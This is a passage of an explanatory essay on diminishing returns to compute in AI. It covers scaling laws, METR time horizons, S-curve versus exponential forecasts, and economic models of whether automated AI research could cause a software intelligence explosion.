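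One suggestive case in their data is the army's Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing. American factories had made these in large quantities before the war, so wartime orders added relatively little to past production. If returns are logarithmic, savings should have been small. The branch's contract prices actually rose, while those of the other branches fell. More expensive cloth or higher wages could explain the rise, and the economists left the branch out of their main estimate because it behaved so differently.

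## AI capability against compute and time

Companies have increased the effort they put into AI far faster than any industry described so far increased its own. One easily counted part of that effort is compute, the amount of calculation it takes to train or run an AI model. Developers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. If GPT-4 were plotted one metre from zero on an ordinary axis, GPT-3 would be 1.5 centimetres from zero and GPT-2 a fifth of a millimetre. Most charts of AI progress therefore use a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor and the three models are almost evenly spaced.

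Logarithmic returns appear as a straight line when performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, in this way. Accuracy rose in nearly straight lines with both the compute used in training and the compute used while answering. OpenAI described this in the caption as smooth improvement. Ord points out that, because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same lines show very serious diminishing returns. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, a straight line means a power law, and how steep it looks depends on how the designer stretched the axes.

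### Chess, weather and oil

The pattern is older than language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
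| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold (five programs) | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Thompson and his co-authors conclude that exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains. If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves, a program must check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore lets it look one move further. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three directions takes eight times as much calculation.

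The result depends on the unit, as it did for transistors. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a 242-point lead gives a ratio of about four to one. Chess performance is therefore logarithmic when measured in Elo points, but follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.6 when measured by the ratio of expected scores.

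Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws directly to all five measures. The power laws explained 63% of the variation in Go, more than the logarithm did, and 80% in chess, less than the logarithm did. They explained about as much as the logarithm in weather and protein folding. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because those for the power laws describe variation in the logarithm of performance. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, and power laws with exponents that small are hard to tell from logarithms.

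The estimates also attribute to computing power some of the gains that came from better software, since both improved over the same years. A modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop processor would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with far more computing power. The oil estimate has a different problem, because it implies that BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power stayed the same, which could not continue for even a decade.

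Chess programs kept getting stronger after the incentive to spend disappeared, because software improved and the chip industry, which had plenty of other customers, kept making computing power cheaper. The cost of the computers that ran the best programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell.

### The scaling laws

In 2020, OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws" for language models, which relate a model's loss to its compute, data and size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. It fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

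Ord defines accuracy as one divided by loss, which makes the compute required proportional to the twentieth power of accuracy. In the growth equation used earlier, that is a difficulty exponent β of 20, compared with at most 7.2 for corn. He notes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required rose that steeply. In DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" study, loss fell even more slowly than a power law predicts. One explanation is that text is never fully predictable, so loss has a minimum above zero.

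The exponent of 20 applies to loss, but people buy models for what they can do. GPT-3 wrote noticeably better than GPT-2, although the difference in loss was modest. Ord accepts that real-world benefits may scale much better than the technical measures, and he thinks this is why the scaling laws impressed AI companies. The laws were reliable, companies could still spend much more, and a system that could replace much of human labour might be worth the cost.

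Forecasts from scaling laws can be too low. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of a model's programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. At that rate, a billion-dollar model would reach only 80% and a trillion-dollar one 90%. But the best results had already passed those figures when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

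### An index and a time horizon

Two measures now dominate the discussion of AI progress, and they seem to show progress following different curves. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI builds by combining many tests. It works somewhat like an Elo rating, because the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty determines the expected score. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year.

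METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty based on human working time, not of how long the AI works.

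*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for the best models. More recently it has doubled about every four months.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which is 2.32 doublings. If we attribute all progress to compute, the arithmetic is as follows:

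- The index gains 15/2.32, or about 6.5 points, with each doubling of compute. Returns are logarithmic.
- The time horizon doubles three times a year, so it grows eightfold while compute grows fivefold. It is then proportional to compute raised to the power of 3/2.32, or about 1.3. Returns are better than proportional, and each doubling of compute makes the horizon about 2.4 times as long.

The ECI and the time horizon seem to disagree mostly because they measure the same progress in different units. The economic writer and investor Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months. The index therefore behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon.

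Which unit is better depends on what longer tasks are worth. If an employer pays people by the hour, a task that takes them eight hours costs twice as much as one that takes four, and the time horizon is a sensible measure of value. A commenter in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) calls this an implausible simplification. An AI that can finish a whole project might be worth far more than one that can finish half of it. But an AI that can do week-long tasks adds little for a user whose tasks all take an hour.

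### What the comparison leaves out

Better algorithms also contribute to progress. Ord cites an earlier Epoch estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If so, when compute grows fivefold in a year, the effect is that of fifteenfold growth. The time horizon is then proportional to this "effective compute" raised to the power of 0.77, so returns diminish, and the index gains only 3.8 points per doubling of effective compute.

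The relationship with compute has also changed over time. With a doubling time of seven months, the exponent for raw compute is 0.74 instead of 1.3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best explanation separated "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

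METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, a doubling of compute at Anthropic now comes with nearly twice as many index points as before, and a single figure for returns to compute is misleading.

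Outsiders can't check this for each model because the leading companies have not published how much compute they used to train their 2026 models. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the score might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. In the second case, the company would have moved further along the same curve sooner than expected.

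Results also depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people who set the human times were skilled but new to each problem. Naam compares the time horizon with AI companies' data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

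Part of this gap exists because an expert who knows a project finishes tasks faster than METR's newcomers do, perhaps up to ten times faster. This difference affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, so the slower growth is the more important finding. But that finding covers only a few months at one company, and Naam's correction for badly specified tasks is uncertain.

### Tests that run out of points

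*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses falling gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, as evidence of diminishing returns. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

Test scores can show diminishing returns even when ability improves steadily, because they cannot exceed 100%. If a model starts by answering half of the questions correctly and its odds of a correct answer double every year, its score rises to 67% after one year, 80% after two and 89% after three.

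| Year | Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain in the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The yearly gain falls from 16.7 to 2.9 points even though growth in ability never slows. El Louadi's figures look much like this. Even if the odds of a correct answer tripled or quadrupled each year, the gains would eventually have to shrink, and mistakes in the answer key would make them shrink sooner.

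Near the top of a test, the failure rate is a better guide to progress than the pass rate. In CSET's forecast, the first tenfold increase in budget raises the pass rate by 10 points and the second raises it by 5, so the gain halves. The failure rate falls from 35% to 25% and then to 20%. These are relative drops of 29% and 20%, so returns still diminish by this measure, but less sharply.

El Louadi also argues that AI progress shows no sudden acceleration, using a chart on which the "observed" loss of AI models falls in a straight line. But he calculated that line from the growth of compute and the 2020 scaling law, not from measured losses. The law contains no breaks, so the line couldn't have shown a break even if there had been one.

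Returns to AI research may still be diminishing, and the scaling laws are much better evidence of that. The ECI partly avoids the problem of a maximum score by giving more weight to harder tests as models master the easier ones.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on compute

If algorithms improved independently of compute, progress would continue at a fair pace even if companies stopped building larger models. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech measured how much compute individual innovations saved at different scales to test how much of the past improvement in algorithms was independent of compute.

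Most of the innovations the researchers tested saved about the same share of compute in small models as in large ones, and together they cut compute by less than a factor of ten. Two innovations saved a larger share as models grew. One was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process many pieces at once. The other was the Chinchilla study's finding that developers should train smaller models on more data. These two account for 91% of the total gain when the researchers extrapolate to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they call the 2025 frontier. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 already used more compute than that, so the share at GPT-4's scale would probably be larger.

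Gains from algorithms are difficult to separate from gains from compute when a new design's advantage grows with compute. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the fifth root of compute, and companies use five times as much compute each year. The advantage then grows by 38% a year without any further inventions. An analyst who compares each year's best model with an LSTM would see steady algorithmic progress, while one who compares it with a transformer would see none.

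The result also qualifies Ord's claim that better algorithms have only reduced the compute needed by a constant factor and have not improved how quality scales with compute. That claim fits most of the innovations in the MIT study, but the two that mattered most made the curve itself less steep. If companies stopped increasing compute, much of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop too, unless somebody made another discovery of that kind.

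### The cost of longer tasks

A reasoning model uses compute both in training and every time it answers, and longer answers use more. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) examines reinforcement learning, the training method in which a reasoning model practises on problems and learns from its successes. He concludes that most of the gains come from models learning to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. A company must therefore pay for the longer reasoning on every task, in addition to the one-time cost of training.

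METR's chart doesn't show how much the AI's attempts cost. If the time horizon grows eightfold in a year but the cost of an attempt grows twelvefold, the cost per hour of human work replaced rises by 50%. The best AI would be getting more capable but less economical compared with hiring a person. Ord thinks costs may be growing faster than the time horizon, but he found only weak evidence of a noisy trend in METR's limited data.

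An 8-hour horizon at 50% reliability is also much less useful than it sounds if failures are expensive. In Ord's simple model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. An AI with a 50% horizon of 70 minutes then has a 99% horizon of only about one minute. A rival analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord has since called pretty convincing, found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20. The cost of a reliable AI worker is therefore very uncertain, even when the 50% horizon is known quite well.

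### Exponential or S-curve?

METR fits an exponential to the time horizon by fitting a straight line to its logarithm. The original fit had an r² of 0.98. On its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because early data can't determine an S-curve's ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed METR's exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each the best available at its release. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured horizons in minutes, as METR does, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the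 exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the S-curve was bound to have an advantage. It was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and his co-authors then judged both curves in minutes. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. When errors are measured in minutes, a 20% error on a 150-minute horizon adds 900 to the sum of squares. Predicting 30 seconds for a model whose horizon is 3 seconds adds only 0.2, although it is wrong by a factor of ten. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential.

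Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they judged both curves on the data used to fit them. They say they were trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their choice of data also matters, because the 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December 2025.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. If the inflection came in June, halfway to the ceiling, the ceiling would be roughly four hours.

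The next model released was above the S-curve, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but even the bottom of that range is above four hours. METR's original exponential was also too low, since starting from o3 and doubling every seven months would have given only about five hours by February.

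### A model with two S-curves

Ge and colleagues proposed another model, which treats AI capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the ability to reason, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. This combined model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then flattens, so these results, which come from models released in the spring, are little evidence against it.

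Multiplying S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can provably produce a long period that looks exponential, followed by a plateau. In the simplified model behind the proof, each technology adds equally to the growth rate until it levels off. With three technologies, growth falls from three units to two, then one, then almost zero. In METR's data, growth has accelerated instead, with the doubling time becoming shorter since 2024. The model version fitted to these data can reproduce the acceleration because it allows reasoning to improve at a separate rate.

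METR's latest results are the first real test of the two-part model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them on 20 November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to an account of the update in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. If that account is right, there was no plateau in the summer. There is also little sign of the milder slowdown considered in a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, in which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026.

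These long horizons are hard to measure because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and the best models had begun to solve nearly all of its tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to METR (2026). When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". The November update includes much longer tasks, but a working week is still well beyond the range METR has most experience measuring.

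The update also suggests that progress depends on whether success is easy to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models could improve exponentially at programming while improving much more slowly at choosing what research to do.

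The disagreement is about whether new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues argue that growth will end if no breakthrough as large as reasoning follows it, and they leave others to judge how likely that is. Ord similarly thinks that a long upward trend could be a series of S-curves, each building on the last, as it was for Moore's law. A curve fitted to past time horizons contains no information about future inventions.

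### How long do unexplained trends last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. When that isn't possible, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. AI has been improving rapidly since about 2019, so he would expect that to continue for another seven years. He puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

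The number follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. By the same arithmetic as for gaps between records, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. With t = 7 and s = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% after seven more years. (Strictly speaking, seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula gives some probability to extremely long trends.)

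The rule is useful against people who announce a plateau every year. Alexander cites official forecasts that repeatedly showed solar power's growth levelling off, when in fact it kept growing. But he chose these examples because the sceptics were wrong. His essay also includes the airspeed record, where a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 1970 would have been badly wrong.

The answer also depends on when the trend began. If the current trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it has lasted only about two years, and the chance that it ends within two more is about 50%. That start date is at least as reasonable as 2019, because Epoch AI found that progress changed pace with reasoning models. We are also not observing the trend at a random moment, because people write essays about a trend when it has become spectacular.

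A bigger weakness is that we know some of what drives AI progress. It has relied on compute growing severalfold every year, and companies have to pay for the chips and electricity. A forecaster who knows this should ask how long spending can keep growing, as Alexander himself recommends.

### If compute grows more slowly

The table uses the earlier arithmetic to estimate roughly what would happen. It starts from 15 index points a year with fivefold growth in compute, and assumes that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. In the middle column, all progress depends on compute. In the last column, 40% of progress comes from algorithms that would improve at the same pace regardless of compute. This is about the share implied by Epoch's estimate that better algorithms cut compute needs to a third each year.

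| Yearly growth in training compute | All progress depends on compute | 40% comes from independent algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 15 points; horizon doubles every 4 months | 15 points; every 4 months |
| Threefold | 10 points; every 6 months | 12 points; every 5 months |
| Twofold | 6.5 points; every 9 months | 10 points; every 6 months |
| 1.4-fold | 3 points; every 19 months | 8 points; every 8 months |
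| None | 0 points; no growth | 6 points; every 10 months |

A company would get growth of roughly 1.4-fold a year by spending the same amount every year on chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years. The MIT study suggests that the middle column may be closer to the truth for basic training, because most past algorithmic gains depended on scale. The Anthropic data are evidence against this, since progress there sped up without faster growth in compute.

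The table may overstate the effect of a slowdown if companies can use their compute better, for example by shifting some of it from training to answering difficult questions. It may understate the effect if slower growth also leaves researchers with less compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

Whether compute keeps growing depends on innovation pressure. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple every year, and argues that more compute leads to better products, which bring in more revenue to pay for more compute. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord doubts that compute drives revenue this directly, and thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. If he is right, a fall in customer demand would slow the growth of compute, and therefore progress in AI.

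Ord expects the boost from scaling to become about half as important as it has been since 2020, with an "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026. He thinks developers are running out of good text for basic training, and that reinforcement learning has room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in compute. METR is more optimistic about the near term. It saw no evidence in its review of Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, although Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

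The slowdown Ord expects might show up earlier in the cost of using an AI to finish a task of a given length than in the time horizon. He points out that the time horizon could keep rising in 2026 partly because companies spend more on each attempt. Tracking the cost per task would require METR or the companies to publish it regularly.

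## Whether automated AI research can outrun diminishing returns

In the examples so far, people decided how much effort went into a technology by hiring researchers or buying equipment. AI could be different because it can do some of the research that leads to better AI. If each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, progress could speed up even as improvements get harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration comes entirely from AI systems improving AI software, while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

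### The argument from history

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists invent instruments and computers that make them better at science, yet he saw no explosion in scientific progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although far more people worked on it in the later period. He thought this was because discoveries get harder to make and large fields have trouble sharing what they learn. He expected exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress in AI research too.

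In many fields, steady progress has taken exponentially growing research effort, but this doesn't show that the feedback loop from automating AI research would be too weak. The technology may be improving more slowly than effort grows, or much faster. In the US economy, total factor productivity grew about a third as fast as research effort, whereas the number of transistors on a chip grew five times as fast as the effort behind it. If a chip with twice as many transistors could have done the work of twice as many chip designers, the supply of designers would have grown five times as fast as steady progress required, and progress would have accelerated.

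The feedback in ordinary science is also much weaker than in automated AI research. A faster computer saves a physicist some time, but it doesn't do the work of a second physicist.

### When effort grows with the technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a similar reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The history of science isn't direct evidence on this, because human brains stayed much the same while technology improved, so Yudkowsky looked to human evolution instead. Natural selection kept improving our ancestors' brains without any sign that each gain took far more selection than the last, so he thought returns might be high. This is weak evidence, since evolution selected brains for survival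 and not for designing better brains, and nobody has measured how strong the selection was.

The growth equation for chips and crops makes the question more precise. A technology's growth rate is αSA^(−β), where A is its level, S is research effort and β is the difficulty exponent. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so S is proportional to A. Substituting this gives:

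growth rate of A = c A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. When A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last. The table compares this with flat effort, where the factor is 2^β.

| β | r = 1/β | Flat effort: each doubling takes | Reinvested effort: each doubling takes | Reinvested effort: time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
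|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times as long | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times as long | the same time | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as long | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |

The returns parameter r is the number of doublings of software efficiency produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the efficiency gains are reinvested in research, progress accelerates when r is greater than 1 and slows when it is less than 1. This r is the constant a from the law of logarithmic returns, with progress measured in doublings of efficiency, so logarithmic returns can still allow an explosion. At r = 2, progress would keep slowing if research effort stayed constant, but reinvesting the gains would produce any number of doublings within about three and a half years.

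Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The arithmetic used in the table gives an r of about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The second case would reach infinite progress after eight months, so something the model leaves out must stop it before then.

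### Does a gain multiply the researchers?

The result depends on the assumption that each gain doubles the amount of research, as it would if twice as many copies of a system did twice as much useful work. Suppose instead that a field starts with one researcher, every doubling of cumulative effort brings one gain, and each gain adds only one researcher. The tenth gain then takes about 49 years, far less than the 512 years it would take one researcher working alone, but progress still slows. If each gain doubles the number of researchers, every gain takes about eight months.

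Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns depends partly on whether another 15 points on a capability index multiply a system's research output or add to it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in new capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. They say self-improvement could make growth faster still, but they expect practical obstacles to turn it into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite.

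Most models avoid this problem by defining A as efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models therefore describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, while each system's intelligence stays the same. He treats the models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Speeding up without an explosion

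Progress could become very fast even if r is less than 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve 32-fold in ten months. Forethought considers this roughly equal to a year of improvement in leading AI systems today, including gains from more hardware.

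Research could also speed up because companies buy more computers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. They argue that once the two totals are similar, total research effort will grow much faster than it ever has.

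They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. With logarithmic returns, this would require effort to double ten times as often. If effort now grows by 5% a year, it would have to grow by 63% a year, but the compute used to train leading models has been growing much faster than that. Returns to software research would not need to exceed any threshold. However, the speed-up would happen only if AI work could replace every other kind of research effort, and it would last only as long as computing power kept growing.

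### Estimates from software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought divides a median improvement of 28% a year across many kinds of algorithm by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this estimate, since most of those people were not trying to invent better algorithms.

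Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used more careful statistics in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each version improves. They measured efficiency by how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one, and effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day.

| Software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Next doubling takes, if effort is reinvested |
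|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 1.16 times as long |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.81 times as long |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.78 times as long |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.61 times as long |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.95 times as long |

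(The interval for chess follows from its standard error of 0.15. The last column assumes that r = 1/β.)

Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Simple division would have given 2.4 for chess, almost three times the better estimate. The two estimates differ because neither efficiency nor effort grew at a steady rate. Stockfish, for instance, improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

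The last column overstates the slowdown in chess. Erdil and colleagues allow for duplicated work by raising effort to the power λ, as in Charles Jones's growth equation, so r equals λ/β. They estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. With reinvestment, each doubling would then take only 6% longer than the last, not 16%. The condition for acceleration is still r > 1, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

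### Why the estimates are so uncertain

For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions, which gave r a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37. That one average narrowed the range a lot, but it can't show whether the growth equation describes the field.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. A chess program may benefit from the few people who work on it and from thousands of others who study game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster than the broad one, so counting only the narrow group gives a lower estimate of r. Researchers also tend to move into fields that look promising, so some of the apparent effect of effort on progress may arise because expected progress attracts researchers.

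More years of data are of limited help when technology and effort both grow at steady rates, because the data can then be used to estimate the ratio between the two rates but not λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, where productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel. For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data were equivalent to about three independent observations.

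They also checked whether those figures show that research raises productivity at all. Their estimate of r was about 0.25, similar to the original study's, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13), as they could for chess (p = 0.004). It would be strange if research did nothing for productivity, so I read this mainly as a warning about how little we can infer from two smooth trends. That applies equally to Chollet's argument and to the replies.

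Forethought's best guess was that r for AI software is between about 1 and 4. It got there by raising estimates like those in the table, because companies improve trained models with better prompts and tools, and because software progress creates abilities that efficiency figures miss. It thought each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Forethought judged the size of these adjustments rather than measuring it, and without them the evidence from AI fields suggests a value not far above 1.

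### Tasks that only people can do

In the simple model, AI systems do all the research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers what happens when they do only some of it. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and a parameter θ determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, overall progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. If one of two equally important tasks becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean only doubles.

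Suppose machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in the United States, and they suddenly become infinitely productive. The laboratory can move that third of its budget to people, which gives them 1.5 times as many resources. The machines' tasks also stop limiting the rest of the work, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.5. The total speedup is therefore a factor of 2.25, however intelligent the machines are. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need microscopes or buildings, the total speedup is a factor of 1.44.

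The limit rises quickly if machines also take over work that people do now. Infinitely productive machines would make research 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of people's tasks, 9 times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them.

The best evidence on θ comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated it for hundreds of fields of science and technology. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study looked at combinations of people, not of people and machines. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large statistical study that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

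Bottlenecks should be worst where research requires slow physical work. Jones expects superintelligent machines to speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, but to have an enormous effect on pure mathematics and software design. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar pattern. AI research is closer to software design than to drug development because it doesn't involve waiting for patients to recover. However, it does require experiments on expensive computers, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running.

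### Two thresholds

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines the two approaches. He objects that in the simple model, enough first-year computer science students could replace any star researcher. In his version, AI progress affects research through greater efficiency, which lets the same computers do more work on tasks that AI can already do, and through greater capability, which lets AI do new tasks.

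An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress, as in Jones's model. Capability gains alone leave a fixed number of automated researchers to cover more and more tasks. Each type of improvement has its own returns parameter, and the lower of the two determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

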